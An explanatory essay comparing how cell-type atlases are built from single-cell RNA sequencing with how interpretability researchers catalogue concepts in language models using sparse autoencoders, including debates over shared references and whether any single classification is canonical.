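# What cell-type atlases teach about cataloguing the concepts inside large AI models

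## How a cell atlas and a catalogue of model concepts are made

A cell atlas is a reference collection of cells from a body or an organ, sorted into named types according to the genes each cell uses. Biologists publish atlases so that any laboratory can compare its samples with a common standard. A concept catalogue is a labelled list of units that interpretability researchers have found inside an artificial neural network. Each label names something the unit appears to represent, such as a bridge, an alphabet or a kind of legal language. These catalogues are newer and less settled than cell atlases. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between input and output.

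Biologists and interpretability researchers both start with a very large table of numbers with unlabelled rows. Each row represents a cell in the biologists' table and a fragment of text in the interpretability researchers' table. An algorithm searches the table for structure, and people or software then name what it finds. Biologists have been doing this longer and have met more of the difficulties, so their experience may be useful to anyone who wants to build a shared catalogue of model concepts.

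Biologists have sorted cells into types for more than 150 years, by shape, position and function, and later by particular molecules. In *The Human Cell Atlas*, Regev, Teichmann and colleagues (2017) described the molecular part of that work as largely ad hoc, since it relied on markers found by accident or picked for convenience. They proposed an international project to define every human cell type by its molecular profile and to connect those profiles with the older descriptions. Earlier methods averaged over all the cells in a piece of tissue, which Regev and colleagues compared to studying London through its average inhabitant. The project became feasible once laboratories could measure cells one at a time.

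The corresponding date for model concepts is the autumn of 2023, when two papers published within a few weeks of each other showed that a fairly simple tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), could extract thousands of readable units from a language model. The papers were *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). Three years later, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies of SAEs.

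### From a tissue sample to a named cell type

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but a muscle cell and a nerve cell use different ones. When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it, and the number of copies roughly measures how active the gene is. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies in each cell. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019) sets out the usual procedure and applies it to a published set of cells from the lining of the mouse intestine.

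The laboratory first digests the tissue until the cells separate, then catches each cell in its own droplet or in a small well on a plate. Chemicals in the droplet break the cell open and copy its RNA into DNA. Every molecule in one droplet receives the same barcode, a short tag that identifies the droplet. Many protocols attach a second tag that differs from molecule to molecule. The laboratory multiplies the material before sequencing, and the second tag makes it possible to tell two original molecules from two copies of one. Software then sorts the sequences by barcode and gene into a table with a row for each barcode and a column for each gene, where each entry is a number of RNA molecules.

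A table for human cells can have 25,000 columns, many of them mostly zeros. A zero can mean that the gene is off, or that the cell held a few RNA copies of it and the chemistry captured none. *Eleven grand challenges in single-cell data science* (Lähnemann, Köster and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the uncertainty in such data to the tiny amount of material in a single cell.

Some rows come from droplets that were empty, held two cells, or held a dying cell whose RNA had leaked out through a torn membrane. To find these rows, analysts check the total count for each barcode, the number of genes detected, and the share of molecules from mitochondria (small bodies inside the cell that keep their RNA when the rest escapes). In the mouse data, Luecken and Theis set the cut-offs at 1,500 molecules and 700 genes. They advise setting lenient cut-offs, because a low count may also come from a healthy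 cell that is relatively inactive.

Two identical cells can give different total counts because the number of molecules captured varies by chance, so the analyst next normalises the counts. The simplest method divides each count by the cell's total and multiplies by a common factor. A gene with 4 of the 2,000 molecules counted in one cell and a gene with 8 of 4,000 in another both become 20 per 10,000. This method assumes that all cells began with the same amount of RNA, which is false for a tissue of large and small cells. Luecken and Theis prefer a method that estimates the scaling from pools of cells. The analyst then replaces each normalised value x with log(x + 1). Zeros stay zeros, and equal differences now represent equal ratios, at least for larger values.

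The analyst then shrinks the table by keeping the 1,000 to 5,000 genes that vary most from cell to cell and running principal component analysis, which replaces the gene columns with a few weighted mixtures of them. The first mixture captures as much of the variation as a single number can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. In the mouse data, the gains levelled off between the fifth and seventh mixtures. A few numbers can summarise thousands of genes because genes do not vary independently. Many belong to gene programs, which are sets of genes whose activity rises and falls together, and one cell can run several programs at once.

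The distance between cells in this smaller space now measures how similar they are. Software links each cell to its nearest neighbours, commonly between 5 and 100 of them, to form a graph. A standard algorithm called Louvain then searches the graph for communities, which are groups of cells with more links to one another than expected from their total number of links. Each community is a cluster, and every cell belongs to exactly one. The analyst sets the resolution, which controls how finely the algorithm divides the graph.

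At this point, each cluster has only a number. To name it, the analyst compares its cells with all the others, ranks the genes that are more active inside it, and looks up the top ones, called marker genes, in the literature or an existing atlas. In the mouse intestine, high activity of the gene *Tff3* pointed to goblet cells, which produce mucus, and *Defa24* pointed to Paneth cells, which release antimicrobial substances. Luecken and Theis emphasize this comparison with known biology because a clustering algorithm will divide any data it receives, and only a successful match shows that a division is meaningful.

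Even a good match doesn't settle whether a cluster is a cell type or a cell state. A cell type is a lasting identity, such as being a particular kind of neuron, while a cell state is a passing condition, such as dividing or running short of nutrients. Cells of the same type can end up in different clusters if they are in different states. Regev and colleagues admitted that biology had no rigorous definition of either term.

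A recent lung-cancer study, *Single‐Cell Dissection of Inflammatory Suppression and Stemness Plasticity*, still used this recipe. It kept 2,000 variable genes and 15 components, built a neighbour network and chose a resolution of 0.7. Researchers build a reference atlas by combining many labelled datasets. They have to correct for batch effects, which are differences caused by how each laboratory produced its data rather than by the biology. Another laboratory can then place its own cells on the finished atlas without rebuilding it, a procedure called reference mapping.

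### More concepts than neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation, which also reflects the text before it. The model learns to compute these numbers during training, as it gradually adjusts to predict the next token, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them.

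A neuron is an individual computing unit in a model's hidden layers that outputs a single number. Many neurons respond to more than one recognisable thing, which makes them hard to catalogue, even though they are the obvious units to use. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A label covering all of these would explain very little. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

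Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first full account of why this might happen. They hypothesized that a network can represent more features (their word for properties of the input) than it has neurons if each feature corresponds to a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons, instead of to one neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that fit almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, they cause interference, which means that when one feature is active, others seem slightly active too. A network can tolerate this if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because then few are present together.

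"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, using a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, and the network has to tolerate or filter out that false signal.

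Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks and thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. The idea of superposition nonetheless set the direction of the field, although researchers still dispute whether it is a reason to give up on interpreting individual neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes the idea in one chain of inequalities. The features active at a given moment are far fewer than the neurons, the neurons are far fewer than the features, and the features are far fewer than the patterns they can form.

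If this is right, the activations contain a long list of concepts in compressed form, and sparsity makes it possible to recover them. Recovering a long sparse list from a short dense one is an old mathematical problem called dictionary learning, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves approximately with relatively little compute. SAEs were originally trained on language models to recover these concepts.

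### From a piece of text to a named latent

A researcher starts by choosing a model and a layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4, late enough for many concepts to have formed but before the layers that specialise in predicting the next token. The researcher then runs the model on a large amount of text and collects the layer's activations, which for GPT-4 covered 40 billion tokens.

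The SAE is a small separate network that learns to rebuild these activations. In the version that Gao and colleagues introduced for language models, it works in two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is one activation, a list of d numbers, and b is a learned offset of the same length. The encoder, W_enc, is a table of weights with n rows, and each row gives a score for one dictionary entry, called a latent. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so nearly all of the n numbers in z are zero. The decoder, W_dec, holds a direction for each latent. The second line multiplies each active latent's direction by its value in z, sums the results and adds the offset back to give the reconstruction, x̂.

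Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its rebuilt version. The loss does not measure whether the latents match concepts or whether a person can understand them. Researchers hope that an SAE that must rebuild every activation from a few parts will do best with the parts the model itself uses, but as Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, a low loss does not show that it has found those parts. For this reason, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reserves "latent" for what the SAE learns and "feature" for the concept the model is supposed to contain. Many other papers call both features.

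The 2023 studies instead let any number of latents be active and encouraged sparsity by adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the latents' total strength, λ‖z‖₁. This works, but it also pulls every strength towards zero, and TopK was attractive partly because it removes that bias. Another variant, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold and sets the latent to zero below it. McDougall and colleagues used JumpReLU for the SAEs they released for Google's Gemma 3 models, targeting averages of 10 to 150 active latents.

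The researcher also fixes n, the dictionary size, before training. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on it, concentrating on one with 4,096. Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million, and Templeton and colleagues to about 34 million. A larger dictionary adds new latents and also tends to split existing ones into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns from several layers, or several models, at once, using a single set of latents for all of them.

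After training, a latent has a number and a direction but no name. To name it, a researcher sorts a large body of text by how strongly each passage activates the latent, then reads the top passages. For latent 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, the top passages were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the latent easy to label. Passages about other bridges, monuments and tourist sights activated it less strongly.

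Describing millions of latents by hand is not feasible, so researchers use a language model. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages that activated a latent and asked for a description, which serves as an automated label. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, one was labelled as legal terms and court cases and another as words beginning with "w". A third was labelled "actions performed by a subject or object", which would fit most English sentences. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a label as a hypothesis about the latent, so it needs testing. The simplest concept catalogue is a dictionary with a label on each latent.

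Bricken and colleagues studied one latent in enough detail to show an advantage of the method over examining neurons. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their model's training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they removed the latent's contribution from the activation, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, which suggests that the model was using that direction. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small fraction, so a catalogue of neurons alone would have missed this latent. They chose it partly because it was easy to analyse, so the example shows that such latents exist but provides little evidence of how common they are.

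### One activation with two latents, one cell with one cluster

As an invented example, suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, the SAE has four latents, and k is 2. For a sentence about driving out to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's activation is x = (4, 2, 1.1). The offset is b = (1, 0, 1), so x − b = (3, 2, 0.1). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. It then scores each latent by multiplying each number in the latent's direction by the matching number in (3, 2, 0.1) and adding the products.

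| Latent | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Travel plans | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Paris | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Monuments | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.88 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) = (4, 2, 1). It differs from the original by 0.1 in the last coordinate, which gives a loss of 0.01. The "monuments" latent scored 1.88 only because its direction partly overlaps with the bridge direction. Superposition causes this kind of interference, and TopK removed it here. If the travel part of the activation had been 1.8 instead of 2, TopK would have kept "monuments" instead of travel, and the reconstruction would have been badly wrong. Training reduces such errors by adjusting the encoder, which in a real SAE can differ from the decoder.

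Suppose a goblet cell from the mouse intestine is dividing. It is running the gene programs for making mucus and for cell division, and both affect its row of the count table. But the clustering step assigns the cell to only one cluster, such as cluster 7, which the analyst has named "goblet cells". It records no strength for that assignment and no second entry for cell division.

In the SAE's notation, assigning a cell to one cluster would give a list z with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, and the best reconstruction would be the cluster's average profile. K-means, an older alternative to Louvain clustering, works this way. Several SAE latents can be active in one item, and their contributions add up, so a latent resembles a gene program more than a cell type. The table below compares the two pipelines.

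| Step | Cell atlas | Concept catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Tissue sample | Text run through a model |
| Single item | One cell | One activation |
| Measurements per item | Counts for up to 25,000 genes, many of them zero | Hundreds or thousands of numbers |
| Preparation | Discard damaged cells, scale the counts, take logarithms | Choose a layer, subtract an average, scale |
| Change in dimensions | Down to a few components | Usually up, to thousands or millions of latents |
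| Finding structure | Neighbour graph, then clusters | Sparse code that rebuilds the activation |
| Result for one item | One cluster | Several latents, each with a strength |
| Evidence for the name | Marker genes | Passages that activate the latent most |

The row on dimensions reflects different assumptions about the data. Biologists compress because they believe that 25,000 gene counts contain far fewer independent facts, while interpretability researchers expand because they believe that a few thousand numbers contain far more concepts. In a cell atlas, the zeros are in the input, and some are there because the chemistry missed RNA molecules that were present. In an SAE, they are in the output, because researchers design it to produce them. Activations have no equivalent of the missed molecules, and a model can process the same sentence again and produce essentially the same numbers,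 given the same software and settings. A cell can't be measured again because sequencing destroys it.

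## The case for one shared reference

When Regev and colleagues proposed the Human Cell Atlas in 2017, individual laboratories could already sequence and cluster their own cells. But a biologist who wanted to know which human cell types use a particular gene, and how strongly, could usually find data only for whole tissues or organs. Regev and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to look this up in one place, as the Human Genome Project had made possible for DNA sequences.

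### What biologists wanted from a common map

Regev and colleagues had practical uses in mind. A company designing a therapy that attacks cells carrying a certain protein could check which healthy cells also carry it. Laboratories could use a cell type's characteristic genes to isolate or tag it. Doctors could extend the routine blood count into a census of cell types and their activity, and compare a patient's results with healthy samples.

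A catalogue would have been enough for some of this, but Regev and colleagues proposed a map, which also shows how its elements are related. Matching coastlines on maps of the Earth suggested continental drift, which a list of countries would not have done. The proposed map would position each cell by the activity of about 20,000 protein-coding genes and record its place in the body and the donor's age and health. A cell type would then be a region of the map, and they expected the data to refine this working definition.

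Nobody could build such a map alone, and a dataset is useful to a common map only if others can combine it with their own. The project therefore committed to releasing data immediately, as far as donors' wishes and the law allowed. Regev and colleagues acknowledged that a project of this size could tie a fast-moving field to particular methods too early and draw money away from other research.

Their best early evidence came from the mouse retina. Over a quarter of a century, biologists had used shape and position to define 13 subtypes of bipolar cell, a kind of retinal neuron. When researchers clustered 31,000 of these cells by gene activity alone, they recovered all 13 subtypes and found two more, each with a distinctive shape. If two unrelated methods produce the same types, those types are probably not artefacts of either method. But the retina is unusually orderly, and Regev and colleagues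 admitted that gene activity was harder to match with shape in the neocortex and hippocampus.

### The Human Lung Cell Atlas

Sikkema, Ramírez-Suástegui and colleagues (2023) carried out the plan for one organ in *An integrated cell atlas of the lung in health and disease*. The Human Cell Atlas consortium called the result the first whole reference atlas of a major organ. Its core contains 584,444 cells from 107 people, drawn from 14 datasets, three of them previously unpublished.

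The laboratories behind these datasets had used different names for their cells, some more detailed than others. Sikkema and colleagues first arranged the names in a hierarchy of five levels. The top level has four groups: epithelial cells, which line surfaces; immune cells; endothelial cells, which line vessels; and stromal cells, which support the tissue. The lowest level contains types as narrow as naive CD4 T cells. A laboratory that had only written "T cell" could still contribute labels down to that level of detail. About 94% of the cells had a label at the third level, but only 7% had one at the fifth.

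The team then merged the datasets, using an algorithm that had come out best of 12 at removing batch effects while keeping biological differences, and clustered the result. Many clusters now contained cells that several laboratories had named independently, so disagreements became measurable. The measure was the entropy of the labels in a cluster:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the cluster's cells with label i. If every cell has the same label, H is 0. If 75% have one label and 25% another, H is 0.56. The team treated anything above that as serious disagreement, and 33 of the 94 clusters were above it. In the immune cluster with the most disagreement, many cells that laboratories had labelled as monocytes or macrophages turned out to be type 2 dendritic cells.

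Six lung specialists then renamed every cluster, using the original labels and the most distinctive genes. They settled on 61 cell types, each present in at least four of the 14 datasets. Only 41% of the cells kept their original label. Another 28% received a more detailed one, and 31% a substantially different one. There was no independent standard to check against, so the 31% measures disagreement with the specialists' consensus. Still, it means that separate laboratories, each working competently on its own data, had produced labels that often could not be compared.

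Pooling helped most with rare cells. The original laboratories had identified tuft cells, which make up about 0.01% of the core, in only two of the 14 datasets. After merging, tuft cells formed their own cluster, as did two other rare types, ionocytes and neuroendocrine cells. Relabelling raised the number of datasets in which these types appeared by up to three times. The team also found 335 smooth muscle cells of a kind that, to its knowledge, nobody had described. These gains depended on the algorithm, because two widely used alternatives failed to separate the three rare types.

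Sikkema and colleagues also used the atlas to correct a claim about cancer. An earlier study with few endothelial cells had proposed the gene *ACKR1* as a marker of endothelial cells in lung tumours. Placing that study's cells on the atlas showed that healthy vein cells use the gene too. The apparent difference between tumour and healthy tissue was a difference between kinds of vessel.

The team mapped 35 more datasets, many of them from patients, onto the core, extending the atlas to 2.4 million cells from 486 people. One group of macrophages, marked by the gene *SPP1* and associated with scarring, appeared in pulmonary fibrosis, lung cancer and late-stage COVID-19. It is difficult to find a cell state shared by several diseases when each disease has its own study and vocabulary. Ten of the added datasets fitted poorly. These often came from COVID-19 studies or included children, whereas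 the core describes healthy adults. About 65% of the core data come from people of European ancestry, and some kinds of T cell still do not form separate clusters.

Sikkema and colleagues wanted the atlas to be updated regularly, and they tried one update with a dataset that recorded where cells sat in the tissue. This let them distinguish three finer types among cells already in the core. But the official data portal still lists the atlas as *The integrated Human Lung Cell Atlas (HLCA) v1.0*, and other groups have done much of the later work. *Single-cell reference mapping to construct and extend cell-type hierarchies* adds cell types from pulmonary fibrosis to the hierarchy. *Single-Cell Mapping of Genetic Risk Across Ten Respiratory Diseases* uses the 61 labels unchanged to study inherited risk. *A unified single-cell atlas of human lung provides insights into pulmonary diseases* describes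 a separate, larger atlas, uniLUNG, which covers 9.2 million cells from 1,807 donors. Lung researchers therefore already have more than one shared reference to choose from.

### Where the Human Cell Atlas stands in 2026

The Human Cell Atlas consortium marked its tenth anniversary in Boston in June 2026. In *Human Cell Atlas at 10* (LeMieux, 2026), Holger Heyn, one of the consortium's organisers, says that all 18 of its networks, each responsible for an organ or system, will have published or submitted an atlas by the end of the year. He counts 450 publications and almost 4,000 members in a hundred countries. According to the Sanger Institute's *Human Cell Atlas* page, researchers have profiled more than 100 million cells from 10,000 people, and the 18 atlases will form the first draft of the whole atlas.

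The 2017 proposal envisaged a full atlas of at least 10 billion cells, about a hundred times as many. The organ atlases also differ in their level of detail. *New Human Cell Atlas (HCA) published*, on celltype.info, reports that the kidney atlas divides about a million cells into 123 populations, twice the number of types in the lung atlas. Heyn described a five-year second phase in which the consortium will map where cells sit in tissue, sample more of the world's population and study disease.

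### The argument applied to models

A similar argument for a shared concept catalogue has three premises. Similar concepts recur in different models, labelling them takes enough work that researchers should do it only once, and a common set of coordinates shows where one model differs from the others.

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) make the most direct argument that a shared reference would save work. For each new model, researchers usually train new SAEs, then generate and check descriptions of the latents, which can mean processing billions of tokens. Puri and colleagues call this repeated work a "transparency tax" and propose to build one good catalogue and connect later models to it.

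Let C be the resources needed to build a full catalogue for one model, and A the resources needed to connect another model to an existing catalogue. Separate catalogues for M models take M × C, while a shared one takes C + (M − 1) × A. Puri and colleagues estimate that their method reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of 10 to 100. At that rate, ten models would take between 1.09C and 1.9C instead of 10C.

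The estimate depends on the transferred labels being right, so A should include the work of checking them. The lung atlas gives an idea of how much checking may remain. When Sikkema and colleagues transferred its labels to a new dataset of healthy lungs, 68% of the cells received the right label, 14% received a wrong one, and 18% were left unlabelled because the match was too uncertain. A wrong label in a shared catalogue also spreads to every model connected to it.

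The lung atlas also shows how departures from a shared reference can help researchers decide which cells to examine. In one dataset, certain cells from patients with pulmonary fibrosis matched the healthy reference less well than the same types of cell from healthy donors, and the worst matches had the gene activity most typical of the disease.

For models, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary on four language models and calculated how many of them use each latent:

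N_eff = (Σ nₘ)² / Σ nₘ²

nₘ is the number of tokens on which the latent is active in model m. If the latent is active on 100 tokens in each of the four models, N_eff is 400² / 40,000 = 4. If it is active on 400 tokens in one model and none in the others, N_eff is 1, and the latent may represent something specific to that model. With four separate dictionaries, a researcher would first have to match the latents across models. Researchers already use crosscoders in a similar way to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself.

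Neither saving money nor spotting departures is possible unless the models have a good deal in common to begin with.

### Do different models learn the same concepts?

The best-known reason to expect common concepts comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Images and texts are different views of one world, so a network that learns enough from either should arrive at a similar picture of it. Puri and colleagues explicitly build on this hypothesis.

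Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the 10 most similar images according to the vision model and the 10 captions most similar to its own according to the language model. The score is the share of image-caption pairs that appear in both lists, averaged over all the images. More capable language models had higher scores.

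In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) objected that 1,024 images are too few. If a small collection contains only two cars, each is the other's nearest neighbour in both models. In a large collection, the vision model may match a car with another in the same pose, and the language model with another of the same make. One pair of models scored 0.135 on the original collection, which means they shared between one and two neighbours in ten. The score fell to 0.008 when the search covered 15 million images, and it stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection's size. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

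A larger collection makes the test stricter for any two models, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the fall to this. Stricter testing can't explain all of the fall, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections.

Other critics dispute which part of the convergence is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected the scores for network size. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours survived. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods were so wide that they too reflect broad categories. When they ranked language models by reasoning tests, they also found that alignment levels off in recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports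 that the upward trend continues if the captions are clean and informative, but also finds much weaker agreement between vision and language models than between models of the same kind.

A catalogue for language models needs only agreement among language models, and the critics' own data on this are encouraging. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of photographs and compared how each model ordered the distances between captions within a single category, such as one breed of dog. The correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98. But agreement on photo captions is weak evidence of agreement on computer code, legal argument or deception. The scores also compare whole arrangements of texts, whereas a catalogue consists of individual latents. If two arrangements were identical, a researcher could rotate one onto the other and reuse every latent, but if they are only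 similar, the score does not show which latents carry over.

SharedSAE is a more direct test. Ognev and colleagues gave each of four models, from different developers and with about a billion parameters each, its own encoder and decoder around a common dictionary. The reconstructions captured 80.3% of the variation in the activations on average, against 83.1% for four separate SAEs, so sharing reduced accuracy only slightly. Most latents were active about equally often in all four models. The training procedure encouraged this, since it often selected latents for all the models jointly and rewarded reconstructing one model's activations from another's latents. It did not directly reward shared meaning, but a single description per latent worked about as well as descriptions written for separate SAEs, among the labels clear enough to evaluate. Ognev and colleagues treat the Platonic hypothesis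 as background and claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

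## The case that no single list is correct

A dictionary that works for four models may be only one of several that would work. Biologists have the same worry about cell types. The cells are real, but another equally careful method might divide them differently.

### Types that shade into states

Trapnell (2015), in *Defining cell types and states with single-cell genomics*, pointed out that a single entry on the often-cited list of 210 human cell types can cover a lot of variety. Muscle cells, for example, differ in how fast they contract and in the gene programs they run, and it is unclear which of these differences is big enough to make a separate type.

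Trapnell pictured a cell as a point that moves through a space of possible gene activity. On this view, a cell type is an attractor, a place in the space that nearby cells move towards and return to if pushed slightly away. Two genes that suppress each other and boost themselves are enough to produce three attractors. Only the first gene is active in one, and only the second in another. The third lies between them and is less stable, rather like a stem cell that has not yet committed to a type.

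Attractors would give types a physical basis, but many cells are not at one. When researchers sampled cells as they matured, they found many of them spread along paths between a starting state and one or more end states. Any boundary drawn across such a path is partly a convention. *Challenges and emerging directions in single-cell analysis* describes the states of developing blood cells as surprisingly continuous. Other boundaries are more than a convention, because cells on either side respond differently to the same intervention. *Dynamics of embryonic stem cell differentiation inferred from single-cell transcriptomics* reports separate states in mouse stem cells and experiments that tested them. Forcing the cells to overproduce the gene *Sox2* or *Snai1* lowered the activity of a third gene, *Oct4*, in some states and left it unchanged in others.

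Cell types are usually distinguished from cell states by how long they last, but some states last a long time. According to an article in The Transmitter, experience changes the gene activity of neurons, sometimes persistently. In *A reference cell tree will serve science better*, Domcke and Shendure (2023) instead classify a difference between cells as a state if it does not affect what the cells can develop into. Mature neurons no longer divide, so a lasting change caused by experience would be a state under their rule, although it might look like a type if judged by duration alone.

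In 2017 the journal *Cell Systems* asked researchers to define "cell type" and published their answers as *What Is Your Conceptual Definition of "Cell Type" in the Context of a Mature Organism?* Many of them gave function a central role, but they reached no consensus, according to *Towards a pragmatic definition of cell type* (2021). That article abandons the distinction between type and state. It counts any class of cells as a type if the class has an explicit definition, researchers can identify it in a stated group of organisms, and it is useful for theory. A dividing fibroblast (a cell of connective tissue) then belongs to two types, fibroblasts and dividing cells. Neither type contains the other, so a tree that allows each type only one parent can't place dividing fibroblasts under both.

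### What a tree records

Domcke and Shendure think biologists have chosen the wrong form for their reference for cell types. The clusters in an atlas change with the sequencing technology, the depth of the data, and whether the laboratory measures RNA, proteins or the packing of DNA. An analyst can also subdivide them indefinitely. An atlas arranges cells by resemblance, which Domcke and Shendure compare to the naming of species before Linnaeus. Resemblance at one moment does not show where a cell came from or what it will produce.

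Their model is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm with about a thousand cells that develops the same way in every individual. Biologists watched its cells divide and named each one after its descent. M1, a motor neuron in the throat, has the full name MS paapaaa. The letters trace its descent from the founder cell MS through a posterior daughter, two anterior ones, another posterior one, and three more anterior ones.

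A list that files M1 under "motor neurons" omits this route, so it doesn't show which cells are M1's closest relatives or at which division its line separated from theirs. It also omits timing, which can matter in disease. If a mutant mouse has too few platelets, comparing its cells with a list would reveal the shortage, while a tree could also show whether the platelet branch had started late or stopped partway.

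Descent alone is not enough to classify cells, even in the worm. Its IL1 and IL2 neurons come from different founder cells but are practically indistinguishable in gene activity. Domcke and Shendure therefore propose a tree that combines descent with gene activity. Each segment of a branch would group cells with a similar past, present and future, and the tree would keep only the patterns that recur across individuals. A cell's name might be hepatocyte-A-E14-65, meaning a liver cell of kind A, from a mouse embryo at day 14, 65% of the way along its branch.

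This proposal is an argument against lists more than against a single reference, since Domcke and Shendure want one tree for each species. They expect the tree to stay stable because development repeats itself and later scientists can measure it again. The proposal's main weakness is that the best tracing methods edit the genome, which rules them out in people. A human tree would have to rely on related animals, embryo models grown from stem cells, natural mutations and inference. Xia and Yanai (2019) proposed a rival layout in *A periodic table of cell types*, a table whose rows and columns reflect development.

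### When different measurements agree

The best reply to these arguments is that biologists find some of the same divisions whichever method they use. Zeng (2022) reviews work on the mammalian brain, starting from gene activity and asking whether the cells' other properties divide them in the same way. The agreement that Regev and colleagues reported for bipolar cells extends to the mouse retina as a whole. Separate studies of its anatomy, function and gene activity each identified about 130 types of neuron, and the cells' responses to light match their other properties well.

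The evidence from the cortex is more mixed. Researchers used Patch-seq, which records the electrical behaviour, shape and gene activity of the same neuron. By gene activity, each area of the mouse cortex has about 110 types, grouped into far fewer subclasses. In the motor cortex, the three measurements agreed on the subclasses. Within a subclass, shape and electrical behaviour changed gradually from one type to the next, and neurons of the same type sometimes varied. For the inhibitory neurons of the visual cortex, researchers had to define groups at a level between subclass and type before all three measurements reliably predicted one another. Long-range connections fit even less well. They differ between subclasses, but their variation within a subclass does not readily follow gene activity.

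Zeng concludes that types form a hierarchy, with fairly sharp divisions near the top and blurred ones near the bottom, and that describing this hierarchy is more meaningful than fixing a number of types. Gradual variation can also be real. In one large family of excitatory neurons, for example, gene activity changes steadily from the upper to the lower layers of the cortex.

Zeng suggests that some connections and functions should not define types, because they may come from experience or from the network around the cell. That is reasonable, but it leaves a loophole in her test, because a biologist who can reclassify any awkward measurement as a state will more easily find that the remaining measurements agree. The test is strongest when researchers decide beforehand which measurements count.

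### Why the activations do not single out a dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. The argument that SAEs cannot be relied on to find a unique set runs as follows:

1. Training rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations accurately and for using few latents at a time.
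2. Different dictionaries can do this equally well, or nearly so.
3. The activations then give no reason to prefer one of them.
4. The dictionary that a researcher ends up with therefore depends partly on choices such as its size, and on the random start of training.

Leask and colleagues illustrate the second step with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. One dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and rebuilds a blue square by adding "blue" to "square". Another has nine latents, one for each combination. Both can rebuild every activation perfectly. The nine-latent dictionary does better on the training objective because only one latent is active at a time instead of two, although most people would call the six latents more basic.

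Even the six directions are not unique. We can add any fixed list of numbers v to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions without changing any reconstruction, because v cancels whenever a colour and a shape occur together. The same labels still apply, but a researcher who strengthened "blue" alone would now push the model in a different direction.

The ambiguity disappears under some known conditions. Suppose that an activation is x = Dz, where the columns of the dictionary D are the latents' directions and the code z has at most k non-zero entries. If a second code z′ with at most k non-zero entries gave the same x, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ would have at most 2k non-zero entries. If no direction in any set of 2k is a weighted sum of the others, this is possible only when z = z′, so the code is unique once the dictionary is fixed.

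For the dictionary itself to be unique, apart from the order and scale of its latents, the activations must also come from such a dictionary, its size and k must be known, and the data must include enough varied examples of different latents occurring together. The coloured shapes lack this variety because "blue" and "square" always have the same strengths. If the two strengths varied independently, the activations for blue squares would spread over a plane. The nine-latent dictionary would then fail, because its single "blue square" direction could not rebuild them all.

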